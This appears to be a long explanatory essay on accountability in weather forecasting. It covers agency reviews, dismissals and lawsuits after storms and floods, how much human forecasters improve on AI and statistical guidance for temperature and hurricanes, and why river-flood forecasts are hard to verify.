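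The drawback is that the people applying the standards usually know the outcome, and a decision looks less reasonable after a disaster. Competence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A forecaster could follow every step and still forecast temperatures two degrees too high all winter, which only verification would reveal.

### How the National Weather Service reviews itself

After a significant event, the NWS can review its own work. The lightest form is the after-action review, in which the people who worked on the event meet for at most two hours, ideally led by someone who did not work on it. They discuss what happened, what went well and what they can improve. The agency's template marks the summary as not for public release.

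A national service assessment is more formal, and the National Weather Service (NWS) publishes the result. The agency's leaders can start one after multiple deaths, major economic damage, extensive media coverage or unusual attention to the agency's performance, but they are not required to.

Under the 2016 rules, the team's leader must come from outside the affected region. If there are two leaders, they cannot both work for the NWS. The team needs at least one member from outside the agency. It also needs an expert in social or behavioral science, because part of its job is to find out how people responded to the warnings. All members must be federal employees or state, local or tribal officials. University researchers and private forecasters can advise the team but cannot vote on its conclusions.

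The agency's charter for its assessment of the January 2016 blizzard shows what such a team does. Six people had up to $20,000 and about a week to visit offices, with a draft due two months later. They were to examine the forecasts of the storm's northern edge, near New York, and a dispute over how observers had measured snow at Reagan National Airport. They were also to review an event two days before the blizzard, when about an inch of snow paralyzed Washington although forecasters had predicted it well. The team was to find out whether messages about the blizzard had drawn attention away from the forecast for the smaller storm, something accuracy scores do not measure.

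The team's leader has the final say over the report, though the affected offices and the agency's lawyers, legislative staff and press officers comment on drafts. The process should take 180 days. Reports may praise people by name, but they may attribute a deficiency only to an office or a larger unit, not to an individual or a job title.

Headquarters tracks the recommendations in a database, and a council of senior managers decides which ones become tasks, who is responsible and when each is due. But managers can close a recommendation without carrying it out if they have what the rules call a valid reason, such as a lack of money.

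Under another provision, a new assessment team should not repeat a recommendation from a previous assessment and can only mention the problem in the text. Headquarters should keep its own record of repeats. The aim is presumably to avoid duplicate tasks, but anyone who counts the recommendations in the published report will miss the problems that earlier reviews failed to fix.

The National Weather Service judges its assessments by whether they follow policy and whether staff track the recommendations. It could instead check whether warnings improved afterwards. Improvement would be hard to measure for rare events, but without measuring it the agency can't tell whether the assessments work.

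### Budapest and Valencia

Politicians and courts sometimes get involved. On August 20, 2022, Hungary's national holiday, the national weather service forecast a severe storm over Budapest that evening, so the government postponed a huge fireworks display. The storm missed the city. The service apologized and explained that forecasts are uncertain. Two days after the holiday, the responsible minister dismissed the service's president, Kornélia Radics, and her deputy, Gyula Horváth. Their colleagues publicly asked for them to be reinstated. In 2024 a state-owned company, HungaroMet, took over the service's work.

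A single wrong forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster. In 2006 a storm had struck the same celebration and killed several people, so the government had good reason to postpone the display even for a modest chance of another. If a 20% chance is enough to justify postponement, then even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, no storm will come on about four out of five evenings postponed at that level of risk. To judge the Hungarian service fairly, the minister would have needed its record over many forecasts.

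On October 29, 2024, floods in the Spanish province of Valencia killed more than 220 people. The national weather agency, AEMET, had issued a red warning, its highest level, that morning. The regional government did not send an alert to mobile phones until after 8 p.m., when the water had already swept through several towns. An investigating judge opened a criminal inquiry, and in March 2025 she named two former regional officials as suspects, the minister responsible for emergencies and the minister's emergencies deputy. Her inquiry has centered on the late alert, and therefore on what officials did with the information they had. Carlos Mazón, the regional president, announced his resignation in November 2025.

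Unlike an internal review, a criminal inquiry can compel testimony. But it has to determine who is guilty, so witnesses volunteer less. It can also take years, as it did after the L'Aquila earthquake.

### Texas, one flood later

Several reviews of the July 4, 2025, flood on the Guadalupe River have covered different subjects. The Office of Inspector General mainly studied the local NWS office, where six of 27 positions were vacant that night. Three of them had been vacant since May 2025, when staff took government incentives to leave.

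The vacant jobs included the warning coordination meteorologist, who deals with county officials before and during emergencies, and the science and operations officer, whose duties include evaluating the accuracy of the office's forecasts and warnings. Staff shared the work, with help from regional headquarters. Nobody had assessed the risk of leaving the jobs empty.

Staff told the inspectors that the vacancies had not affected their forecasts, alerts or support for Kerr County. The office had extended two shifts the evening before, and the two lead meteorologists on duty from 2 to 7 a.m. both testified that staffing had been sufficient, even in hindsight. Their testimony is useful, but they were judging their own work, and the inspectors had no comparison with a fully staffed office. Forecasters could not reach the county's emergency coordinator until 6:19 a.m., an hour after the river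 crested at Hunt. A coordination meteorologist might have arranged a better way to reach the county beforehand, or might have made no difference.

Senator Chuck Schumer told Scripps News that the review "confirmed what we feared" about cuts to the agency, although Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* also reported staff testimony that suggested otherwise. NOAA wanted the 65-minute goal applied only to averages, and pointed to the local office's average notice of 99 minutes across 43 flash floods from July 2 to 6. The Inspector General replied that an average would hide how little notice some communities had received. The review contains no recommendations, and the Inspector General is studying staffing across the country separately.

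Journalists disagreed about the forecasts from the start. Meteorologists interviewed for Scientific American's *Texas Flood Forecasts Were Accurate but Not Sufficient to Save Lives* (2025) considered the alerts timely. Lee and Aton (2025), in *After deadly flood, Texas looks to improve its weather forecasts*, wrote that the service had struggled to predict the flood and that experts were urging the state to pay for its own forecasting. Both accounts can be right, because forecasters warned of flash flooding hours ahead, but their first river warning for Hunt, at 3:19 a.m., predicted only moderate flooding. They did not raise it to major until 4 a.m.

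State legislators looked mainly at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the river. In June 2026 a joint committee adopted a 115-page account of the camp's poor emergency planning, according to Texas Public Radio's *Report heading to Texas leaders cites Camp Mystic emergency planning failures* (2026). In *One year after Hill Country floods, report details 'cascading failures'* (Asch, 2026), an investigator who co-wrote a report on the camp discussed its "cascading failures". Kerr County Lead, a local news site, complained in *The monster in the canyon* that the legislators had left the weather largely unexamined. At 7:10 p.m. on July 3, a national forecasting center had sent Central Texas forecasters a message about "concerning trends" in storms over the Hill Country. The site expects such details to matter in the lawsuits under way.

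In July 2026 the Guadalupe flooded again. *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood* (Martinez, Foxhall and Ashby, 2026) reported two confirmed deaths. Weather officials said they had taken the same approach to warnings as the year before. Residents took the alerts more seriously, and local responders had better tools. The state had approved $50 million for warning systems and other protection, and required more sirens and stricter safety rules for camps, according to Inside Climate News' *Another Round of Floods Devastates Texas Hill Country*.

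The two floods are not fully comparable. In 2025, 7 to 12 inches of rain fell on a small area, mostly within three hours at night, whereas in 2026 the rain came in several rounds over days. Still, the approach to warnings was similar in both, and more than 130 people died in 2025 and two in 2026. A death toll is therefore a poor measure of how well the forecasters did, and rewards or punishments based on it would mostly reflect other things.

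### Suing over a forecast

Americans who believe that a bad federal forecast harmed them can sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The National Weather Service's *The NWS Accident Investigation, Litigation, and Recommendation Process* (2024) describes the steps. They must first present a claim to the agency within two years of the event, and can sue if the agency denies it or six months pass without a decision. Collecting evidence can take one to three years, and a judge decides the case without a jury. The forecasters who were on duty may have to testify about what they did, but government rules forbid them to testify for a private party against the United States.

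By that timetable, people harmed in the Texas flood have until July 2027 to present a claim. Their main obstacle would be the reasoning in *Brown v. United States*, the case about the drowned fishermen and the broken buoy. The law exempts the government from liability for a "discretionary function", meaning a choice that involves policy judgment. The appeals court, the First Circuit, held that this exemption covers decisions about how much to spend on buoys and how reliable to make forecasts. It therefore did not need to decide whether a working buoy would have led to a better forecast. The court also reasoned that forecasts often fail, so the cost would have no limit if every injured person could win by finding an expert to say that the government should have done better.

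In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not apply when an employee disobeys a specific mandatory rule, because such a rule leaves no choice to make. The exemption will usually cover a forecaster who misjudges a storm, but it may not cover one who skips a step that the agency's binding procedures require. This gives an agency a reason to phrase its instructions as advice, which would protect it in court but make its procedures a weaker standard for its staff.

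### Learning or punishment

The case for review without blame rests on candor and incentives. Forecasters who expect no punishment are more likely to admit that they misread the radar or didn't know whom to phone, and the agency needs to know this to prevent a repeat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and sometimes asks the NWS for help, tries to protect that candor. It has no power to find anyone liable, and litigants cannot use its finding of probable cause as evidence, though they can use the testimony and facts it collects. Coast Guard boards, by contrast, look for both safety problems and parties at fault.

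Punishment also changes warnings. Suppose a forecaster personally loses A after a false alarm and M after a miss. Apart from professional duty, it pays that forecaster to warn whenever the probability of the event is above

A / (A + M).

If a miss harms the public 20 times as much as a false alarm, the forecaster should warn when the probability of the event is above 1/21, or about 5%. A minister who dismisses people as readily for a false alarm as for a miss raises that cutoff to 50%. A prosecutor who pursues only misses lowers it to zero, so forecasters protect themselves best by warning every day. In this model, punishing errors leaves the cutoff unchanged only if the forecaster's personal losses keep the same 20-to-1 ratio, and dismissals and trials are not adjusted that precisely.

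There are several arguments against relying on review alone. The NWS writes its own assessments, chooses which events to assess and can close a recommendation for lack of money. The agency published a wrong definition of tornado lead time for years before outsiders found the error. Bereaved families may reasonably doubt a report whose writers cannot criticize individual staff. Some failures, such as sleeping through a shift or falsifying an observation, deserve punishment.

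These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the case for review is mostly about honest errors of judgment and the case for punishment is mostly about misconduct and neglect. Services can separate the two by asking whether the forecaster did what the job required with the information available at the time. The courts draw a similar line between discretion and mandatory rules. Under this test, the minister in Budapest would have asked whether the forecasters had followed their procedures and stated how uncertain they were, and could not have judged them from the storm's path alone.

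## Do human forecasters still improve on the models?

Even a competent forecaster may publish a forecast that is worse than the guidance it started from. A service that has kept the unedited guidance can check for this by scoring the guidance and the official forecast against the same observations. The difference between the scores measures how much the forecaster improved or worsened the guidance.

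Some algebra shows when an edit pays off. Suppose the guidance is too low by d degrees and the forecaster raises it by e. The squared error goes from d² to (d − e)², so

gain from the edit = d² − (d − e)² = e(2d − e).

An edit improves the forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size needed. If the guidance is 31°C and the temperature reaches 33°C, raising the forecast by three degrees still helps, but raising it by five makes it worse.

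Over a season, edits unrelated to the guidance's errors make forecasts less accurate. For example, a forecaster who moves each temperature a degree up or down on a hunch adds 1 to the mean squared error. If the guidance is typically off by 1.5 degrees, its mean squared error is 2.25 and the edited forecast's is 3.25. Forecasters can improve on the guidance only if they know something it does not already take into account.

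The result also depends on which guidance the service saves for comparison. Forecasters look better against a raw computer model than against one whose systematic errors a statistical program has corrected. They also look better if they have seen newer observations than the model had, although an automatic update could use those observations too.

### The record before AI models

In the early 1970s the National Weather Service began sending its forecasters statistical guidance, produced by equations fitted to past model output and past observations. The equations turned a model's large-scale forecast into a temperature or a chance of rain for a particular station. In 1977 Leonard Snellman, a senior scientist at the agency, warned of a "meteorological cancer". Snellman feared that forecasters would pass on the computer's numbers without analyzing the weather, and would then be unable to tell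 when the numbers were wrong.

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak et al., 2014) compares model guidance with forecasts from the national center that predicts rain and temperature for the whole United States. Over two decades, the center's next-day forecasts of an inch or more of rain were 20 to 40% better than those of the two main American models and 5 to 15% better than ECMWF's. Its forecasters also improved on the standard statistical guidance for high temperatures several days ahead, with generally large gains when they changed that guidance by at least 8°F. But they did not beat the best guidance available at about the same time, an ensemble that software had corrected for bias and adjusted to local detail.

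### Edited and unedited forecasts in Australia

Loveday and colleagues describe how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology made comparing its forecasters with the models part of daily work. Its system, Jive, started as a research project in 2015 and went into regular service in 2022. Loveday and colleagues often express gains in lead days of skill. A forecast gains one lead day when it becomes as accurate as forecasts made a day later used to be, so that Monday's forecast for Thursday is as good as Tuesday's used to be. Computer models have historically gained about one lead day per decade.

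| Forecast | What forecasters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Northern Territory, dry season of 2016 | Edited the guidance | Accuracy fell; leaving the guidance mostly alone later gained more than a lead day |
| Extreme heat, all Australia, summer of 2019–20 | Adjusted the guidance in extreme conditions | Gained about one lead day |
| Wind, southwestern Western Australia, winter of 2023 | Corrected a bias they had traced to bad data | Gained one to two lead days |
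| Daily chance of rain | Recalibrated percentages that were too low | Gained half a lead day to one lead day |
| Wind on high mountains, summer of 2017–18 | Applied their own editing techniques | Beat the guidance, and the Bureau then automated the techniques |

Forecasters in the Northern Territory did not know their edits were making the temperature forecasts worse, because they had no access to the scores. Once they and their managers saw the results, they mostly stopped editing the guidance. Dry-season weather there changes little from day to day, so the guidance probably made few errors that a person could foresee, and many of the edits may have been little better than guesses.

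Forecasters elsewhere also came to rely on the automated temperatures, but they kept adjusting them in extreme heat because they believed this made the forecasts better. Ordinary scores, which average over all days, could not show whether they were right. Suppose the mean squared error is 4 on ordinary days and 9 on very hot days, which make up 3% of the total. If forecasters cut the hot-day error by a third, to 6, the overall error falls from 4.15 to 4.06, a 2% change that is easy to miss.

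The Bureau therefore turned to Taggart's score for extremes, setting the threshold at each station to a temperature that only 3% of its record exceeds. By this score, forecasters gained about one lead day at short range during Australia's "Black Summer" of catastrophic bushfires in 2019–20. The gain was statistically significant for forecasts one to three days ahead. This was one exceptional summer, though, and forecasters may add less in heat that is merely unusual.

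The largest gain came in southwestern Western Australia, where readings from the nonstandard wind gauges had biased the automated forecasts. Once forecasters could see the bias on Jive's dashboards, they systematically corrected for it. The gain of one to two lead days equals 10 to 20 years of model improvement at the historical rate. It was this large because the automated forecasts were so badly biased, and it will last only until the Bureau fixes them.

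For the mountain peaks, the Bureau's scientists interviewed the forecasters who were beating the guidance, wrote their techniques into a program and ran it on past cases. The program beat the old guidance. Five to seven days ahead, it also beat the forecasters whose techniques it used, since a program applies a technique to every forecast, which a busy person may not do. Similarly, when the Bureau split its wind forecast in two, a simple linear equation predicted the peak wind in each hour better than the forecasters had.

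So when forecasters beat the guidance by a method that someone can write down, their advantage tends to be temporary. After the Bureau copied the mountain edits into the automated system, the gap between edited and unedited forecasts should have shrunk, and a manager looking only at the latest scores might conclude that forecasters had stopped contributing. To credit them for the improvement, a service would have to keep running the old guidance unchanged for comparison.

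Loveday and colleagues work for the Bureau and chose these cases to illustrate what Jive can do, so the cases do not show how often edits help overall. They do show that forecasters' beliefs about their own edits are unreliable evidence, because forecasters were confident about their edits in both the Northern Territory and extreme heat cases but right in only one.

### Hurricane tracks

The guidance at the National Hurricane Center changed abruptly in 2025, the first season in which its forecasters used AI models in real time. Google DeepMind developed the most accurate of these models in partnership with the center, training it on weather data going back to 1940 and records of past storms. The model produces an ensemble of forecasts, and the center scores the average of their tracks.

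Cangialosi and colleagues compared it with the official forecasts on identical cases. The table shows the average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
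| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

From 24 to 72 hours in the Atlantic, the model's errors were 15 to 18% smaller than those of the official forecasts, though the report's summary describes the model as "slightly" better at short range. That wording makes more sense in terms of skill, the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a baseline. At 48 hours the baseline's error was 191 miles, and the official forecasts had 74% skill while the model had 78%. With that four-point difference, the official error was 19% larger than the model's.

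DeepMind's 60-hour Atlantic forecasts, with an average error of 50.8 miles, were about as good as the official 48-hour forecasts, an advantage of roughly half a day. In the eastern Pacific, its four-day forecasts were nearly as good as the official three-day forecasts, an advantage of most of a day at long range. These comparisons are approximate because the sets of cases differ a little between forecast ranges.

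The National Weather Service was slow to acknowledge this. In its *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, published in early 2026, Hogsett asked readers to focus on the official forecast as the most skillful, "surpassing any individual model forecast". That was a fair description of earlier seasons. From 2023 to 2025, the best individual model with a full record in the Atlantic, ECMWF's, had about 5% less skill than the official forecasts. But the National Hurricane Center's own tables show that the claim was not true of track forecasts in 2025.

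The forecasters have a reasonable defense of their 2025 results. The Atlantic comparison included a dozen models and consensus aids, so the best one may owe part of its lead to luck, and nobody could have known in August 2025 which one would win. Forecasters also had good reason to be wary of DeepMind's model because it was new. The official forecasts beat all three consensus aids in the Atlantic through 96 hours. However, forecasters could see DeepMind's output, so some of that gain may have come from giving it more weight than the consensus did.

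This defense does not work for 2026, because forecasters already knew which model to watch. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, reported that DeepMind's model was ahead of the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, calculated the figures from preliminary data through September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. In mid-October, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported that the model was still ahead in both oceans.

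The center published its verification of the 2025 season on March 30, 2026, so its figures for 2026 will probably come in the spring of 2027. They will mostly cover the Pacific, because the Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026). Two good seasons are strong evidence that the model predicts storm tracks better than the official process did, but weaker evidence of how much better it is in the Atlantic.

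The comparison may also become less informative as forecasters come to rely on the model. In a discussion of Tropical Storm Iselle in August 2026, the National Hurricane Center noted that its forecast track was close to those of DeepMind's model and HCCA, a consensus that corrects the biases of the models it combines. If forecasters follow the best guidance, the official error will approach the guidance's error, and their measured contribution, the difference between the two, will be near zero. A forecaster who checked the model carefully and found nothing wrong would get the same score as one who copied it.

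### Hurricane strength

Human forecasters did better on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official forecasts' wind errors were 7 to 21% smaller than DeepMind's at every lead time. In the Atlantic the two were close. The model was ahead by less than a knot from 36 to 60 hours, and the forecasters were ahead by a knot at 12 hours. The center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that for Hurricane Isaias, which struck the Florida Panhandle in October 2026, DeepMind's model was best on the storm's track but did not do as well as the center's blended forecast on its strength.

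The strongest evidence that forecasters still improve on the models is for rapid intensification. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts had a higher probability of detection and critical success index than the model guidance in both oceans, but DeepMind's model was available for only part of the 2025 season. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* shows a NOAA scientist's analysis of probability forecasts for rapid intensification in 2025. DeepMind's ensemble was the best system two to three days ahead but did poorly at short range. That suggests forecasters should rely on it for early notice and on other evidence, such as aircraft and satellite data, as the storm gets closer.

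Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, shows how hard it can be to separate the forecasters' contribution from the models'. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, the center forecast 125 knots over western Jamaica. It gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, and Melissa came ashore with winds of 160 knots. At lead times up to 96 hours, the official wind forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance.

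The usual subtraction credits forecasters with all of that margin, even though a forecast can beat every model and still owe much to one of them. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that DeepMind's model gave forecasters the confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts. Freedman's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* reported that they also credited it with accurate predictions of rapid changes in strength. To separate the forecasters' contribution from the model's, the center could ask some forecasters to write practice forecasts without seeing the AI output and compare those with forecasts by colleagues who had it.

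People are less clearly needed to choose among models. ECMWF's AI model was excellent on tracks in 2025 but had no skill on wind speed, so its users had to know to ignore its wind speed forecasts. A program can learn this from past errors, as HCCA does. Through early September 2026, HCCA had the most accurate wind speed forecasts, while DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecasts.

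### Accuracy against stability

Hurricane forecasters also respond to the track results by saying that accuracy is not their only goal. A new model run every six or twelve hours can move a storm's predicted landfall far along the coast and then back again. Forecasters prefer to move the official track gradually until they are sure the change is real. Local 10 reports that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this stability, because officials ordering a large evacuation can't easily act on a forecast that keeps changing. Brennan also named continuity as something human forecasters provide.

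The center measures stability by how much successive forecasts for about the same time differ. From 2023 to 2025, its Atlantic forecasts four and five days ahead were more stable and more accurate than those of three leading global models and the HCCA consensus. They were also more stable than the TVCA consensus and about as accurate. Cangialosi and colleagues' comparison of stability leaves out DeepMind's model, which is the one that would show whether forecasters have to give up some accuracy for stability.

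The 2025 Atlantic figures allow a rough estimate of how much newer runs reduce the error. DeepMind's average error was 41.4 miles at 48 hours and 50.8 at 60. If each new run adds fresh information, the squared error shrinks by the amount added, so 12 hours of new information reduce it by 50.8² − 41.4² = 867 square miles, or about 433 for each six-hour cycle.

Now suppose a forecaster copies the model but always moves the published track only halfway to the new position. The published forecast then lacks half of the latest change, a quarter of the one before it, an eighth of the one before that, and so on. The squares of these shares add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, which makes the forecaster's 48-hour error about

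√(41.4² + 433/3) = 43 miles.

The official error was 49.2 miles. By this estimate, changing the forecast gradually accounts for less than 2 of the nearly 8 miles by which the official error exceeded the model's. The rest probably came from the weight that forecasters gave to less accurate models. The estimate treats average errors as if they were standard deviations, and it assumes that every change in the model's forecast reflected new information. If some of the changes were noise, smoothing them did even less harm and may have helped.

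Hurricane Lowell brushed the westernmost main islands of Hawaii in early September 2026, after its track had shifted well to the east over the previous three days. DeepMind's model had much smaller average track errors than the official forecast, but its successive forecasts swung back and forth while the official ones moved steadily east. Franklin, judging this one storm from a plot, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and with better timing. Both can be true because the average error covers every forecast made for the storm, while Franklin was looking at forecasts for the hours of closest approach.

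The National Hurricane Center was too cautious for a while about moving its forecast track for Isaias east. DeepMind's model put landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models initially favored southeastern Louisiana. On the morning of October 7, the Hurricane Center moved its track east but kept it west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of October 9. The delay may have done little harm, because the Hurricane Center also issued coastal watches on the morning of October 7, based partly on the more easterly forecasts, which showed a faster and stronger storm.

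Another objection, on principle, is that a forecaster who now expects landfall 80 miles farther east but moves the track only 40 miles has not published his or her best judgment. Murphy counted agreement between a forecaster's judgment and the published forecast as one of three kinds of goodness in a forecast. The forecaster does this to help users, not to score better, but users who take the track at face value are still misled. The forecaster can respond that 40 miles is the best judgment because the model may swing back.

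The center could test that defense with forecasts it already has. If a model's successive changes tend to reverse, they are partly noise and forecasters are right to discount them. If successive changes in the official track tend to go in the same direction, forecasters are holding back information, and anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the next change.

If the forecasters are holding back, the center could publish its best track and keep the warnings stable instead, for example by waiting until two forecasts in a row support extending a watch when the case isn't urgent. But many people act directly on the track they see on television, so a track that jumps between forecasts could still do harm. The center's verification doesn't measure that harm, so the case for smoothing the track is plausible but unproven.

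### What remains for people, and how to measure it

The best evidence that forecasters still add accuracy comes from two kinds of rare event, extreme heat in Australia and rapid intensification in hurricanes. A service can track this added accuracy with a score that gives extra weight to extremes, provided it chooses the threshold and the guidance it will compare forecasters with before the season starts. It also needs several seasons of data. With only 23 episodes of rapid intensification, as in the Atlantic in 2025, luck would typically move a detection rate of 50% by about ten percentage points either way, enough to hide a real difference between forecasters and a model.

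The wind gauges in Western Australia show that people can improve forecasts by asking why the guidance is wrong. This work matters more with AI models because they learn from old data and start each forecast from current data, and either can be faulty. A service could log the date of each fault that forecasters find, then score the uncorrected guidance alongside the official forecast until someone repairs the fault. The difference between the two scores would measure how much finding the fault improved the forecast.

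A log omits the faults that nobody noticed. To learn how well forecasters spot faults, a service could plant errors in a training copy of the guidance, say by adding three degrees at a few stations, and record how long they take to find them. Repeating the test every year could also show whether forecasters who seldom edit the guidance slowly lose the ability to see that it is wrong, as Snellman feared.

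Measuring how much forecasts change is not enough to judge their stability, because a forecast that never changes is perfectly stable even if it is wrong. A better test is to apply one fixed rule to both sets of forecasts, such as ordering an evacuation when the 48-hour track passes within 60 miles of a county. The service could then count the orders each set would have produced, and how many of those would have been withdrawn or come too late. If DeepMind's tracks led to more withdrawn orders but fewer late ones, emergency managers could say which set of forecasts they preferred.

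**Advice to decision-makers.** Loveday and colleagues report that automation freed forecasters to spend more time helping people make decisions. Hogsett argued that without experts to interpret the models and explain the risk, "lives and property would be at greater risk". That is quite likely true, but accuracy scores don't measure this benefit, because good advice can change what an official does without changing the forecast.

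An exercise could test whether briefings from forecasters improve emergency managers' decisions. A service could give the managers a simulated storm and randomly assign them to receive either the forecast maps alone or the maps with a briefing. It would then compare what the two groups decided, how soon, and how well those decisions would have turned out. During real events, forecasters could record what officials planned before a briefing and what they did after it. These records would be more realistic than an exercise, but they could not show what the officials would have done without the briefing.

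## Why is it harder to hold flood forecasts to account?

To score a forecaster's edits to a temperature map, a service needs the unedited map and a later thermometer reading. River forecasters often have neither an unedited forecast nor a reliable measurement, because their models carry old edits forward from one day to the next and river records may be missing or wrong, especially in a big flood.

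A flood forecast also has several parts that can be wrong independently. It usually gives the peak level, the time of the peak and the time the river will pass a flood threshold. The lowest threshold, called flood stage in the United States, is the level at which the river starts to cause damage near the gauge. Higher thresholds mark moderate and major flooding. A forecaster can get the peak level right but its timing wrong by six hours, and the timing matters more to a family whose only road floods early.

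### Measuring the river

The rating curve, which converts a modeled flow into a water level, is least reliable at the highest flows. Engineers can rarely measure an extreme flood, so they extrapolate that part of the curve. A flood can also reshape the riverbed and make the curve wrong.

Suppose a river's rating curve is flow = 40 × height², with height in meters and flow in cubic meters per second. At 5 meters it gives 1,000. A flood then scours the bed, and the flow at 5 meters rises to 1,200. A forecaster who correctly predicts a peak flow of 1,200 but converts it using the old curve will forecast a height of 5.48 meters, almost half a meter above the actual peak of 5. Scoring the flow forecast instead doesn't help, because the gauge measures only height, and the official flow record is calculated from the same curve and will show 1,000.

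The error can also cancel out. A model fitted to flows from the faulty curve learns to predict a flow of 1,000, which converts back to the correct 5 meters. The level forecast scores well, but the model underestimates the water flowing to the next gauge downstream.

In the worst floods there may be no gauge reading. In the Texas flood, the gauge at Hunt recorded nothing after 5:10 a.m., and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General gives that last reading as the crest. If the river was still rising, the true peak was higher, and anyone scoring the forecasts for Hunt will use a number that is too low. Another of Kerr County's six river gauges had no data to calculate how much notice people received.

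### Two scores for river flow

Hydrologists usually score a series of flow forecasts with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / Σ(o − ō)²

Here f is the forecast flow, o is the observed flow and ō is the average observed flow. The score measures skill against a baseline that always forecasts ō. A perfect forecast scores 1 and the baseline scores 0.

The Kling-Gupta efficiency separates three kinds of error:

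KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²)

The correlation r measures whether forecast and observed flows rise and fall together, α is the forecasts' standard deviation divided by the observations', and β is the forecasts' average divided by the observations'. All three equal 1 in a perfect forecast.

Take five days on a slowly rising river, with flows in cubic meters per second. Persistence here means forecasting the previous day's flow.

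| Day | Observed | Forecast | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 95 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 125 | 120 | 110 |
| 4 | 140 | 130 | 125 |
| 5 | 150 | 135 | 140 |

The forecast's squared errors add up to 550 and the squared distances of the observed flows from their average add up to 1,700, so the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency is 1 − 550/1,700 = 0.68. The correlation is 0.96 and the averages nearly match, but α is only 0.47, so the Kling-Gupta efficiency is 0.47. The low α means the forecast flows vary less than half as much as the observed ones, which is a serious fault in a flood forecast. The two scores are on different scales. Always forecasting the average gives a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of 0 and a Kling-Gupta efficiency of 1 − √2 = −0.41.

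Persistence, which uses the last reading as the forecast for tomorrow, has squared errors of 675 and an efficiency of 0.60. The forecast has a skill of only 19% against it. Persistence is a good forecast on large rivers because they change slowly, and a service that can't beat it doesn't help anyone who can read the gauge. The service's own previous forecast is another demanding baseline. If the evening forecast of a peak is no closer than the morning one, the extra rain readings and the forecaster's work on them did not improve the forecast.

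The average is an especially weak baseline on a seasonal river. Suppose a river averages 100 cubic meters per second in the wet half of the year, with a standard deviation of 20, and 10 in the dry half, with a standard deviation of 2. Forecasting 100 every wet day and 10 every dry day gives a mean squared error of (400 + 4)/2 = 202. The variance over the whole year is 202 + 45² = 2,227. The efficiency is therefore 1 − 202/2,227 = 0.91, and the Kling-Gupta efficiency is 0.93, although these forecasts depend only on the time of year and would miss every flood.

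### Fifteen American river gauges

The National Weather Service was late to start this kind of check. *Hydrologic Verification* (Welles, Sorooshian and colleagues, 2007), whose lead author worked for the agency, scored its river-level forecasts at four places in Oklahoma from 1993 to 2002 and at 11 on the Missouri River from 1983 to 2002. The team compared the forecasts' errors one, two and three days ahead with those of persistence, which assumes the river level won't change. They did this separately for cases in which the river was above flood stage and cases in which it stayed below.

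Below flood stage, the forecasts beat persistence one, two and three days ahead. Above flood stage, they were clearly better at one day and kept some of that advantage at two. At three days, their errors were about as large as those of persistence, and in some years larger.

The forecasts did not appear to have improved over those years, even though the agency had replaced its runoff models, begun estimating rainfall by radar, added rain gauges and given forecasters better displays.

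Forecasters never fed the models more than 24 hours of predicted rain, and in the early years they used none, which partly explains the three-day result. On a small Oklahoma river, a forecast made this way can't anticipate a flood from a storm two days away. Sorting the cases by the observed river level can also create the problem that Lerch and colleagues demonstrated, since a forecaster who added a foot to every forecast might well look better above flood stage.

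The flat trend is limited evidence that the forecasts did not improve. It covers only 15 of the agency's 4,000 forecast locations, and in 1988 and 2000 none of the Missouri gauges recorded a level above flood stage. With so few floods, a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected. But the agency could not show that the upgrades had worked, either.

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, urged the National Weather Service to verify its river forecasts. National verification of river levels began only in 2001, at 173 locations, and reached all 4,000 in January 2006. Welles and colleagues wrote that managers used few of the resulting scores, and that the agency chose improvements based on expert advice rather than measured results. They knew of no systematic verification effort in any other country.

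The agency then set up a team to define standard scores and specify a verification system. In 2008 its Western Region tested new software on one past flood per office, partly to teach staff how to verify forecasts (Werner, Alcorn and colleagues, 2008, *WR Hydrology Verification Final Report*). Forecasts of both rain and flow had generally been too low for a flood on the Truckee River at New Year 2006. River centers' old forecasts are now available in enough detail for outside researchers to score ten years of them against AI models, which would have been impossible for most American rivers in 2000.

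### Who gets the credit for an adjusted model?

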